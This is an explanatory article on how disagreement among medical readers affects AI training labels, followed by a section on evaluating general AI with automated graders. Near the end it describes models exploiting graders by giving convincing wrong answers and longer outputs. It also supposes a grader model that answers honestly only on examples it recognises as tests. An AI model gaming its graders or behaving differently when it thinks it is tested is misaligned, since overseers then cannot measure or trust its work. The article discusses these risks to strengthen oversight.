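The slope of the loss is negative when the prediction p is below the label s and positive when p is above s, so the loss is lowest when p equals s. With a soft label of 40%, the best prediction is 40%. With the majority label "benign", s is 0 and the loss is −log(1 − p). The loss falls from 0.51 for a prediction of 40% to 0.11 for 10% and 0.01 for 1%, so the algorithm keeps lowering the prediction towards zero.

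A model also gives similar predictions for lesions that look alike, so in practice it learns their average label. The next table assumes that five readers vote independently on each lesion.

| Share of all readers who would suspect cancer | Average soft label | Average majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 40% | 40% | 32% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% |

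Majority labels exaggerate the more common opinion, especially when each reader judges similar cases the same way. If the same two of five readers always suspect malignancy in a certain kind of lesion and the other three never do, every majority label for it will be "benign" and the model will learn a probability of malignancy near zero.

If a randomly chosen reader labels each lesion, the label equals the soft label on average. A developer can therefore train a model to predict the spread of opinion without asking several readers about the same lesion, if there are enough similar lesions. If the same reader labels every lesion, the model learns that reader's habits instead.

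### A clinic that biopsies above a 10% risk

Suppose a clinic biopsies any lesion with more than a 10% risk of cancer. For the lesion above, a model trained on soft labels gives a 40% risk, which leads to a biopsy, while a model that fits the majority label gives a risk near zero and the patient goes home without one.

The biopsy is the right decision only if the share of readers who suspect cancer tracks the risk of cancer, and nothing in the training ensures that it does. If 25 of every 100 lesions with a 2–3 vote are cancers, the soft label leads the clinic to the right decision, even though 40% overstates the risk. If only three are, the clinic will biopsy all 100 against its own rule.

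The choice of target also matters for lesions that fewer readers suspect. Where one reader in five suspects cancer, the table gives 20% for soft labels and 6% for majority labels. These fall on opposite sides of the clinic's threshold, and only biopsy results can show which side is correct.

### Eleven consultants and eleven models

An intensive care study shows what can happen when a developer relies on one reader. For *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (2023), Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues asked 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital to grade the same 60 patient records from A (stable) to E (severely unstable). Each record gave the doses of two drugs and four measurements, such as heart rate and blood pressure. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades.

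They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another database, HiRID. Half the records came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died. Kappa between pairs of models averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. It was slightly higher for patients who died (0.28) than for those who left alive (0.21). A patient's grade would therefore depend heavily on which consultant had labelled the training data.

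Some of this disagreement probably comes from the small training set. One consultant gave grade E to six of the 60 records and another gave it to only one, so the second consultant's model had a single example of the most severe grade. The study had no comparison that would separate this effect from differences of opinion, such as having each consultant grade the records twice and checking how far two models of the same consultant disagreed.

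Sylolypavan and colleagues also trained a model on the majority vote of all 11 consultants, and it classified 25% of the new records correctly. A model trained on the majority vote of only the most "learnable" consultants, those whose individual models best reproduced their grades, classified 44% correctly. They recommend checking learnability before combining labels. That is a useful test of consistency, but a consultant who applied a simple, mistaken rule would also pass it.

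Both scores are below the 50% that a model would get by answering E every time. The researchers counted only A as correct for patients who left alive and only E for those who died, so every B, C or D was an error. A consultant might reasonably give a B to a patient who is about to leave intensive care, which makes these outcomes a harsh test of severity grades.

### A separate output for each reader

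A developer with labels from several readers can keep each reader's labels separate during training. In one common design, the model first estimates the probability of disease, then uses each reader's estimated habits to predict that reader's answer. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance that a joint is inflamed. A lenient reader calls 90% of inflamed joints and 20% of healthy ones inflamed, so the predicted chance that this reader says "inflamed" is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. For a strict reader, with rates of 60% and 2%, it is 19%. Training compares these predictions with the readers' actual labels and adjusts the estimates of both the disease and the readers' habits.

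This resembles a latent class model, except that the image also helps determine the disease estimate. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) traces the same idea in models that draw outlines. Early models estimated each reader's errors, and some newer ones can produce an outline in a chosen expert's style.

*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* (Jamaludin, Windsor and colleagues, 2026) used this design for MRI scans of the joints between the spine and the pelvis. Two readers had scored the training scans in up to three sessions. The model had one output for each reader in each session, one for each reader's consistent answers, and one for the answers on which both readers always agreed.

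In one study, models did worse when trained and tested on one reader's scores than when trained and tested on consensus labels. Because the test labels changed along with the training labels, the result doesn't show which labels train a better model. Consensus labels also leave out the disputed cases. In one of the trials used for testing, three readers reported fatty lesions in 70%, 42% and 91% of the joint regions, and all three agreed on only about half. The model's AUC of 0.95 for fatty lesions in that trial applies only to that half.

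A simpler option is to train a different model for each reader and average their predictions. Campi, Tondo and colleagues tried this in *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026), using images of organoids, small clumps of tumour tissue grown in a laboratory. One expert marked about 60 healthy organoids per image and the other about 40. The researchers compared the averaged predictions with those of models trained on a random mixture of the two experts' labels.

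The two approaches found organoids about equally well, but the averaged single-reader models were better calibrated. When a well-calibrated model gives objects 30% confidence, about 30% of them are real. The average gap between confidence and the share of objects that were real was 0.08 for the single-reader models and 0.15 for the others. The loss function alone doesn't explain this, since a model trained on randomly mixed labels should also learn how many experts would mark an object. The comparison used two experts and 20 test images, so it needs repeating on a larger dataset.

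### Experiments that compare soft and majority labels

In *SCALE*, Liu and Hassanpour (2026) compared training labels on images of bowel polyps that seven pathologists had classified. They took eight existing image-recognition models and retrained only the final step, which turns image features into a diagnosis. The table shows the average results. Disputed images are the 164 on which the pathologists split 4–3.

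| Training labels | Calibration error on disputed images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.191 | 0.904 |
| Every label softened by the same amount | 0.151 | 0.904 |
| Labels softened according to the pathologists' agreement | 0.123 | 0.903 |
| Yes-or-no labels plus artificial borderline cases | 0.135 | 0.904 |

Labels based on the pathologists' agreement reduced the calibration error by about 35% but did not help the models rank the images. Softening every label equally, which doesn't require knowing which images were disputed, reduced the error by 21%. The artificial cases in the bottom row, which Liu and Hassanpour made by blending the features of clear cases, did almost as well as the real votes. A developer who only wants a less overconfident model may therefore not need votes from seven pathologists.

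The calibration errors measure how well the models predict the majority label, which on these images depends on a single vote. This scoring can penalise a model for learning the spread of opinion. If 20% of readers would call a polyp positive, a majority of five readers would do so only about 6% of the time, so a model that correctly learned the 20% would appear 14 points too high. This may explain why, when the researchers retrained a whole network, labels close to the raw vote shares gave a larger calibration error (5.5%) than equal softening (3.4%). *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) avoids the problem by scoring confidence against the spread of labels, including on photographs of skin lesions.

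Soft labels had a much larger advantage in a study of prostate cancer. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer*, Mittmann, Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues (2025) had three pathologists mark each of 1,015 tissue images with descriptions such as "poorly formed glands". The researchers trained models to outline these patterns, then converted the descriptions into Gleason grades. On an overlap score that weights each grade equally, the models trained with cross-entropy on soft labels scored 0.63 and those trained on majority labels scored 0.17.

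Majority voting had discarded the roughly 14% of the tissue area where the three pathologists gave three different descriptions. It also removed most traces of the rarer patterns, which often only one pathologist had marked. When the researchers trained models directly on the Gleason grades, where nearly 98% of the area had a majority label, soft and majority labels performed about equally well. Soft labels therefore seem most useful when readers disagree often and some categories are rare. Even so, the soft-label models never ranked the rarest patterns first, including comedonecrosis, an area of dead cells that pathologists use to judge a patient's risk.

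*RaLMPH* (Hong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared more of the targets. Six pathologists each assigned probabilities to seven diagnoses on 698 colon slides. The researchers trained two types of network on these opinions and tested them on another 684 slides, for which experts had agreed on a diagnosis.

| Training target | Accuracy, network 1 | Accuracy, network 2 | AUC, network 1 | AUC, network 2 |
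|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 61.6% | 66.5% | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Soft labels | 61.9% | 69.7% | 0.933 | 0.913 |
| One model per pathologist, averaged | 61.7% | 68.0% | 0.935 | 0.923 |
| Labels estimated as a hidden state | 61.3% | 70.8% | 0.887 | 0.890 |
| RaLMPH | 62.7% | 71.8% | 0.941 | 0.913 |

RaLMPH, the researchers' own method, adjusts a disputed label using similar slides, giving more weight to the pathologists who were closest to the consensus on those slides. It had the highest accuracy with both networks, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between repeated runs, which was typically two to four percentage points. Soft labels never did worse than majority votes in these tests. The hidden-state method had good accuracy with one network but the lowest AUC with both, and its performance fell sharply when the researchers removed some of the pathologists.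 Majority votes and soft labels still performed well with fewer pathologists, which makes them safer choices for a developer with only two or three readers.

These studies all scored models against readers' opinions. In 2025 Lionetti and colleagues noted that researchers had not yet shown that training on uncertain labels improves results, even on their soft measures. The newer experiments suggest that such training can improve calibration, but they don't show that it makes patients' diagnoses more accurate.

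### Disagreement as a clue to the diagnosis

A developer can also train a model to predict disagreement alongside the diagnosis. Abhishek, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2025), in *What Can We Learn from Inter-Annotator Variability in Skin Lesion Segmentation?*, collected 5,111 outlines of 2,394 skin lesions by 15 people. The outlines overlapped slightly less for malignant lesions (average Dice score 0.75) than for benign ones (0.79). The researchers suggest that malignant lesions are harder to outline because they often have irregular or indistinct borders.

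The gap is too small to diagnose anyone from disagreement alone, since scores varied by more than 0.2 within each group. But the disagreement was useful as an extra training signal. Abhishek and colleagues trained models to predict both the diagnosis and the overlap between outlines, with 90% of the weight on the diagnosis. Compared with training on the diagnosis alone, this raised balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 74.6% to 76.5% for one network and from 75.7% to 80.5% for another. Giving most of the weight to the overlap reduced accuracy for some networks.

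The improvement carried over to four other collections of skin images, which had no repeated outlines. A developer who merges several outlines into one and discards the originals would lose the record of where they disagreed. But the benefit came from adding disagreement to the diagnosis, so it doesn't support replacing the diagnosis with the readers' votes.

### More cases or more labels for each case

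Suppose a developer can pay for 3,000 labels, and each reader is right 80% of the time. If one reader labels each of 3,000 cases, about 600 cases will be labelled wrongly. If three readers vote on each of 1,000 cases and err independently, about 104 of the 1,000 will be labelled wrongly, but the model will train on a third as many cases. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) sets up the same kind of comparison outside medicine, with 12,000 examples labelled once or 4,000 labelled three times.

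*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) argues for labelling many examples once if examples are cheap, labels are expensive and the people labelling them are good enough. Czekaj, Ziembla and colleagues (2019), in *Labeler-hot Detection of EEG Epileptic Transients*, tested this with medical labels. Technicians marked brief signs of epilepsy in infants' brain-wave recordings, and the researchers compared four ways to use the same amount of their work:

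- Three technicians label the same moments, and the majority label is used.
- Three technicians label the same moments, and the model receives all three labels separately.
- Each technician labels different moments in the same recordings.
- Each technician labels different recordings.

Having technicians label different moments or recordings, rather than the same ones, improved the detector's average precision by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points over majority voting. About half of this gain came from including the technician's identity with each label. Training the model on three separate labels for the same moments did worse than majority voting, so the benefit came from more varied data.

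The answer could change when cases are scarce. A hospital with only 200 scans of a rare disease can't label more cases, so extra readings may be the only way to improve its dataset. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), a study of models that locate objects in images, found that using fewer images with repeated labels reduced accuracy only slightly and sometimes improved it. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (Bary, Godelaine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise in which more experts review a case only until its label reaches a chosen level of confidence. Easy cases need few readings, which leaves more of the budget for difficult ones.

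### Random error and shared bias

Random error is cheaper to tolerate in training because it tends to average out. Suppose readers give the wrong answer on a random 20% of cases. Among similar images where no patient has the disease, 20% of the labels will be positive, and where every patient has it, 80% will be. A model trained on enough of these labels will give probabilities that are too close to 50%, but it will still rank the patients correctly. If the developer knows the error rate, a simple formula corrects the probabilities:

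true share = (share of positive labels − 0.2) / 0.6

In a test set, the same errors limit a perfect model to a score of 80%. Adding more test cases only makes that misleading figure more precise. It therefore makes sense to use single labels for most of the training data and reserve repeated readings for the test set, or for a small adjudicated set for tuning, as the retinopathy researchers did.

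Extra training cases don't remove a bias that readers share. If every reader misses a certain kind of faint tumour, a model trained on a larger dataset will learn the same mistake more thoroughly, whichever target the developer builds from the readers' labels. Outcomes can supply the missing information, as patients' reports of knee pain did when researchers trained a model on them.

Instructions to readers can also introduce systematic errors. Freeman, Hammel and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling*, interviewed 12 members of teams developing medical AI. A pathology program manager described a project where half the readers interpreted a question differently from the other half, and said that "at least half of our data set was useless". A radiology specialist warned that asking how confident readers are that a condition "may be present"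 adds unpredictable noise. If the aim is to miss as few cases as possible, the specialist would instead ask whether the condition can be ruled out.

Voting could not have fixed the labels in the pathology project, because the readers were answering different questions. Freeman and colleagues found that teams tested their questions on a few trusted readers and revised them before collecting labels at scale. A pilot like this takes far less work than relabelling thousands of slides, but it will not reveal a mistake that all the readers learned in their medical training.

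### An experiment that would settle the choice

Researchers could train the same network on the same cases with each of the six targets, then score each version against patient outcomes. Breast screening would suit this study because programmes keep the mammograms and can find later cancers in medical records. Several radiologists would read each training mammogram independently, then discuss their disagreements. The researchers would test each version on mammograms from a separate group of women with known outcomes, including women whom no reader had flagged.

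The researchers should compare how many cancers each version finds when it recalls the same number of women, and what share of women with a predicted risk near the recall threshold turn out to have cancer. They should also repeat the comparison with a fixed labelling budget, since adjudication and soft labels require several readings per case. The intensive care study came closest to this design because it tested on patients' outcomes, but it didn't include adjudicated labels and had only 60 training records.

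If the version trained on soft labels found more cancers for the same number of recalls, the extra readings would have a clear clinical benefit. If all the versions trained on readers' labels missed the same cancers while the version trained on outcomes found them, a developer should spend money on follow-up instead of more readings. If the version trained on outcomes missed them too, the mammograms might not contain enough information to detect them, and the women would need a different test.

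## What the medical experience offers to the oversight of general AI systems

Developers of general AI systems also have to judge work that has no answer key. A language model may draft a legal opinion, a mathematical argument or advice for a patient, and people or automated graders then decide whether it is good enough. Developers use these verdicts to compare and train models, so a grader's habits can pass into the next model, just as one haematologist's habits pass into a program trained on their labels. Judging a model's work is harder than reading a scan in one respect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that people find it harder to spot a model's mistakes as the model becomes more capable, and may leave more of the judging to other models.

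Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, compare automated graders to the imperfect reference standards that medical researchers use. Several statistical methods for medical tests apply to graders with little change and with the same weaknesses.

### Correcting a grader's pass rate

The share of answers that a grader passes usually differs from the share that are correct, just as the share of people who test positive for a disease differs from the share who have it. Epidemiologists have a formula for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to automated graders:

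true share correct = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a grader of a model's answers, sensitivity is the share of correct answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it fails. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and passes 62% of the answers. The true share of correct answers is (0.62 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.7, or 60%. In a set of 1,000 answers, 600 would then be correct, and the grader would pass 540 of those and 80 of the 400 wrong ones, for a total of 620, or 62%.

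The two figures are close here only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel. The same grader would pass 34% of the answers from a model that is right 20% of the time, and 83% from one that is right 90% of the time. These errors make the weaker model look better than it is and the stronger one look worse, which shrinks the measured gap between them from 70 percentage points to 49.

To estimate the grader's error rates, people label a calibration sample of answers that the grader has also marked. If the sample has 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of correct answers is about 53% to 67%, however many other answers the grader marks. The interval would be just as wide if people scored 200 randomly chosen answers without the grader, so this grader saves no human work. A grader with 95% sensitivity and specificity would cut the number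 of human labels needed by about three-quarters.

Lee and colleagues tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough to give a more precise result than human labels alone, although GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark. There may also be a limit to how many labels a grader can save. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can more than halve the number of true labels needed.

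The formula still works if the calibration sample has a different share of correct answers from the test set, but the grader's error rates must be the same in both. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of reviewers' comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 calibration pairs, the model's sensitivity was 87.1% and its specificity 96.8%. The researchers used these figures to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, assuming that the error rates were constant throughout. The specificity estimate is based on only three errors in 94 pairs. If the model called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be about 2%, but it would be zero if the true false-positive rate were 5% instead of 3.2%. The researchers included this uncertainty in their confidence intervals.

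The correction also becomes unstable when a grader is barely better than chance, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns. If the grader's sensitivity is 0.6 and its specificity is 0.5, the formula divides by 0.1, so a one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a grader that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions for customers and caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. It concludes that a failure rate of zero from such a grader puts no limit on the true rate. A grader that misses four-fifths of the patterns may never report some kinds of failure, however common they are. The conclusion would be too strong if the grader caught a random fifth of all failures, because zero reports in 1,000 conversations would then suggest that fewer than about 15 had failed.

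Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that if the labels contain errors, a grader's measured sensitivity describes only its agreement with people. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, but people also accept a fifth of the wrong ones because they sound convincing. People would then pass 68% of the answers, and the corrected figure would also be 68%. Researchers can correct for known human errors, but only if the grader's errors are independent of them, and a convincing wrong answer is likely to fool both people and the grader.

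### Estimating graders' reliability without an answer key

Researchers who have several graders but no trusted labels can try a latent class model. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) adapts Hui and Walter's two-population method to check whether a program's confidence scores are accurate. It uses cases from different score ranges as the two populations. The method still assumes that the graders are equally accurate in both, which is doubtful if the program is more confident about easy cases.

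*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies a latent class model to repeated verdicts from one grader. The smallest grader it tested passed 88% of correct answers but also 79% of wrong ones. A majority vote over many runs would pass nearly everything, because the grader usually passes an answer whether or not it is right. The latent class model can still use the difference between the two rates, but it can't detect an error that the grader makes on every run.

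A developer often only wants to know which of two models is better. Vossler and colleagues show that the comparison is easier when the grader can give only two scores, such as pass and fail. If the grader's error rates are the same for every model and it does better than chance, the model with the higher pass rate is the better one, even if nobody knows the error rates.

With three or more scores, that no longer follows. Suppose a grader gives each answer a score from 1 to 3.

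| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers scored 1, 2 and 3 | 50%, 10%, 40% | 40%, 40%, 20% |
| True average if the grader is always right | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| True average if the grader gives a 1 to half the answers that deserve a 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

The scores are compatible with both kinds of grader, so we can't tell from them which model is better, and more answers would not help. Vossler and colleagues recalculated the rankings under a range of assumptions about the graders. On five benchmarks, some rankings held up well, but others, such as those for a set of difficult mathematics problems, did not.

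Even the result for two scores fails if a grader marks some models more leniently than others. Goel and colleagues tested this with 8,707 questions that had known answers. Models answered each question twice, once by multiple choice and once in their own words, and nine graders marked the free-form answers without seeing the key. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple choice, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama 51%, so the grader ranked them in the wrong order.

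Goel and colleagues found, after controlling for the graded models' accuracy, that all nine AI graders gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. Excluding a model from grading its own answers therefore doesn't remove the bias.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

A panel of graders provides less evidence than its size suggests if its members tend to be wrong about the same answers. Researchers often express this as a number of effective votes:

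effective votes = number of graders / (1 + (number of graders − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Ten graders provide ten votes' worth of evidence if their errors are independent, but only one vote's worth if they always make the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this on pairs of answers with trusted labels for the better answer. The table gives the results for 400 pairs from the RewardBench benchmark.

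| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| The five open-weight models and six frontier models together | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, but their errors overlapped heavily. If two graders are each wrong about 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 0.6% of pairs. If their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both will be wrong on nearly 5%.

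That panel also had the most accurate majority vote, so a developer shouldn't choose graders by effective votes alone. The number of effective votes is more useful for deciding how much to trust the graders' agreement. Goel and colleagues had earlier found, across 130 models, that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern. The newer results suggest that this pattern has continued.

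Kohli tested nine AI graders from seven model families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The graders tended to make the same mistakes, so their nine votes were equivalent to only 2.2 independent votes. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single grader. Kohli estimates that nine independent graders with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

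But a grader counts as "wrong" here when it disagrees with the majority of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items that divided those people. If 55 people chose one answer and 45 the other, nine graders that all chose the minority answer may share a defensible interpretation. Divided items can't be the whole explanation, because the panel also had about two effective votes on RewardBench.

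Kohli then tried the Dawid–Skene algorithm and a vote weighted by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent graders.

Whether a panel outperforms its best member varies between tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 grader configurations to check product descriptions. The panel had only about 2.6 effective votes but still outperformed every individual grader.

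As with medical tests, the most useful remedy is to obtain trusted labels for some cases. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) concludes that when graders' errors may be dependent, researchers need outside calibration and may be able to calculate only a range for the true rate. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small trusted sample to measure how often the graders are wrong together and to choose a voting rule, then applying that rule to new answers.

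### When more than one rating is reasonable

A trusted sample is harder to define when people can reasonably disagree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings such as whether a comment is toxic, which may depend on the reader's culture. Researchers usually make each rater choose one option, take the majority answer as the label and prefer the AI grader that matches it most often. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every option they consider reasonable.

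Suppose ten people rate two comments.

| | Comment 1 | Comment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only "toxic" is reasonable | 2 people | 0 |
| Only "not toxic" is reasonable | 8 people | 0 |
| Both are reasonable | 0 | 10 people |
| Votes for "toxic" if each must choose one | 2 | 2 |

Both comments have the majority label "not toxic" and the soft label "20% toxic". But if a website removes any comment that at least half its readers could reasonably call toxic, it should remove the second and keep the first. A grader that predicts the forced votes perfectly would treat the two comments alike. Soft labels in medicine also omit which other answers a rater would find reasonable, though the dermatologists' ranked lists of diagnoses partly supplied this information.

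Guerdan and colleagues give three reasons why raters' votes vary: raters interpret the question differently, they make mistakes, or they find two answers reasonable and have to pick one. In the last case, AI graders may choose differently from people. A grader that answers "toxic" whenever both answers are reasonable will then appear inaccurate, even if it identifies the ambiguous comments better than other graders do.

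Researchers compared five commercial language models as graders of toxicity. The grader selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable ratings. Toxicity is an unusually contested category, so the difference may be smaller for medical advice. The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters when to use it. This would require collecting new ratings, because existing sets of human ratings generally contain only forced choices.

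### Tests of automated graders in medicine

MedHELM, a large evaluation of language models on medical tasks, used a jury of models to score answers for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Borgohain and Mariathas report an intraclass correlation of 0.47 between the jury and clinicians, compared with 0.43 among the clinicians. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters.

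The jury passes under the interchangeability view. But 0.43 is low, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* found with chest X-rays that a weak performer can look as good as experts when the experts often disagree. Averaging several models' scores also gives the jury less random error than one clinician, which could explain the extra 0.04.

A study from Rwanda gives a more detailed and less favourable picture. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 clinical questions from 101 community health workers, with answers from five language models and from local clinicians. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) then compared human and automated grading of about 3,000 of the answers.

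Six Rwandan clinicians worked in two groups of three. In each group, two scored every answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, then discussed any scores that differed by more than one point while the third supervised. Five automated graders scored the same answers. Williams and colleagues counted a grader as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if its expected score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

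| Grader | Criteria on which it was equivalent |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 of 11 |
| MedGemma | 3 of 11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 of 11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 11 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 of 11 |
| All five, weighted equally | 1 of 11 |
| Best weighted jury | 5 of 11 |

GPT-5 graded eight criteria too harshly, and Gemini graded eight too leniently. The best jury's result is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose its weights to fit the same clinicians' scores. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the pattern of errors is more informative than the individual results.

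The automated graders agreed with each other more than the clinicians did. The average kappa was 0.53 between pairs of graders, 0.32 between pairs of clinicians, and only 0.22 between a grader and a clinician. A developer who had only the graders' scores might have taken their consistency as a sign of accuracy.

Every AI grader failed on demographic bias, giving nearly all the answers a perfect score when clinicians saw potential bias in some of them. Combining the graders into a jury could not correct this, because none of them had detected the problem. The AI graders also tended to give longer answers higher scores. For each standard deviation of extra length, the odds of a higher score rose by a factor of 3.4 for Gemini, compared with 1.2 for clinicians. But clinicians favoured answers by other clinicians more strongly than any AI grader favoured answers from its own model family.

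In HealthBench, by contrast, OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria. HealthBench's criteria are specific and call for a yes or no, while the Rwandan study used general criteria and a five-point scale. Specific yes-or-no questions may be easier to grade reliably, which would fit Vossler and colleagues' result about two-level scores. The studies also used different models and settings, so the comparison can't establish why their results differed.

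Automated grading cost at most about 12 cents an answer, roughly one seventy-fifth as much as grading by clinicians. Williams and colleagues think it could be suitable for screening out very poor models, but that it is too early to stop using human experts. They also acknowledge that an automated grader might disagree with the clinicians because it is closer to the right answer. They can't test this with their data, because the clinicians' consensus is the reference standard.

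### Where the comparison with medicine fails

In medicine, a biopsy or a later diagnosis can often settle such a disagreement. Some work by general AI systems can be checked in a similar way, because a forecast comes true or a program crashes. But there may be no later event that shows whether a long policy analysis was balanced, or the event may come after developers have trained several more models. Even the Rwandan questions only simulated requests for help, so no patient's recovery could show who had judged the answers better.

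A second difference is that developers often train a model on its grader's verdicts, whereas a tumour doesn't change its appearance in response to radiologists' verdicts. This training rewards whatever the grader passes, including convincing mistakes. Suppose the earlier grader starts with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. After training, the model is still right 60% of the time, but its wrong answers are more convincing, so the grader's specificity falls to 0.5. The pass rate rises from 62% to 74%. A developer who corrects the new pass rate using the old error rates will conclude that the model is now right 77% of the time.

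The Rwandan results suggest that a model trained on Gemini's scores could raise them by writing longer answers, whether or not the extra text helped a health worker. Developers can reduce this risk by having people label a new calibration sample after each round of training, and by testing the model with a grader not used in training. Using a separate grader helps less if both graders make the same mistakes.

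Medical statistics also assumes that readers are not trying to influence the label. They may be careless or biased, but they normally gain nothing from one label over another. A capable model acting as a grader could in principle give honest verdicts on calibration examples it recognises as a test and different verdicts elsewhere. Its measured error rates would then be a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary work.

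It is also unclear how far medicine can help when a model knows more than the people and graders who judge it. Goel and colleagues found some encouraging evidence when they trained larger language models on labels from smaller ones, using 15 tasks with known answers. The larger models started with an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the smaller models scored 79.2%. After training on the smaller models' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%, compared with 86.3% when they trained on correct answers. The larger models gained more when their mistakes were less like those of the smaller models.

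As in medicine, flawed labels were good enough to train on but would have made a poor test. The researchers could measure the improvement only because they had the correct answers.

### Tasks with checkable answers

Developers can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing tasks whose answers software can check. Vossler and colleagues give multiple-choice and numerical questions as examples, and a proof checker can check mathematics written in a formal language. A convincing tone doesn't raise the score on such tasks, and the check works just as well when the model knows more than any available expert. These are good reasons to prefer an automatic check to a panel of graders when training and testing on these tasks.

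But the check covers only what the developer has specified. A multiple-choice question can test whether a model picks the right dose of a drug, but not whether its explanation suits a health worker in a Rwandan village. A model can also reach the right option through faulty reasoning. Clinical guidelines could serve as an answer key for some medical questions, but Williams and colleagues note that the guidelines are rarely comprehensive and that many poorer countries lack a full set.

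A grader that does well on checkable tasks may do much worse on others. GPT, Claude and Grok averaged 92% on RewardBench, which includes questions about mathematics and factual accuracy. The same three graders averaged 71% on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of human judgements about which answers are better and safer. A developer who used error rates from RewardBench to correct the graders' safety verdicts would greatly underestimate how often they were wrong.
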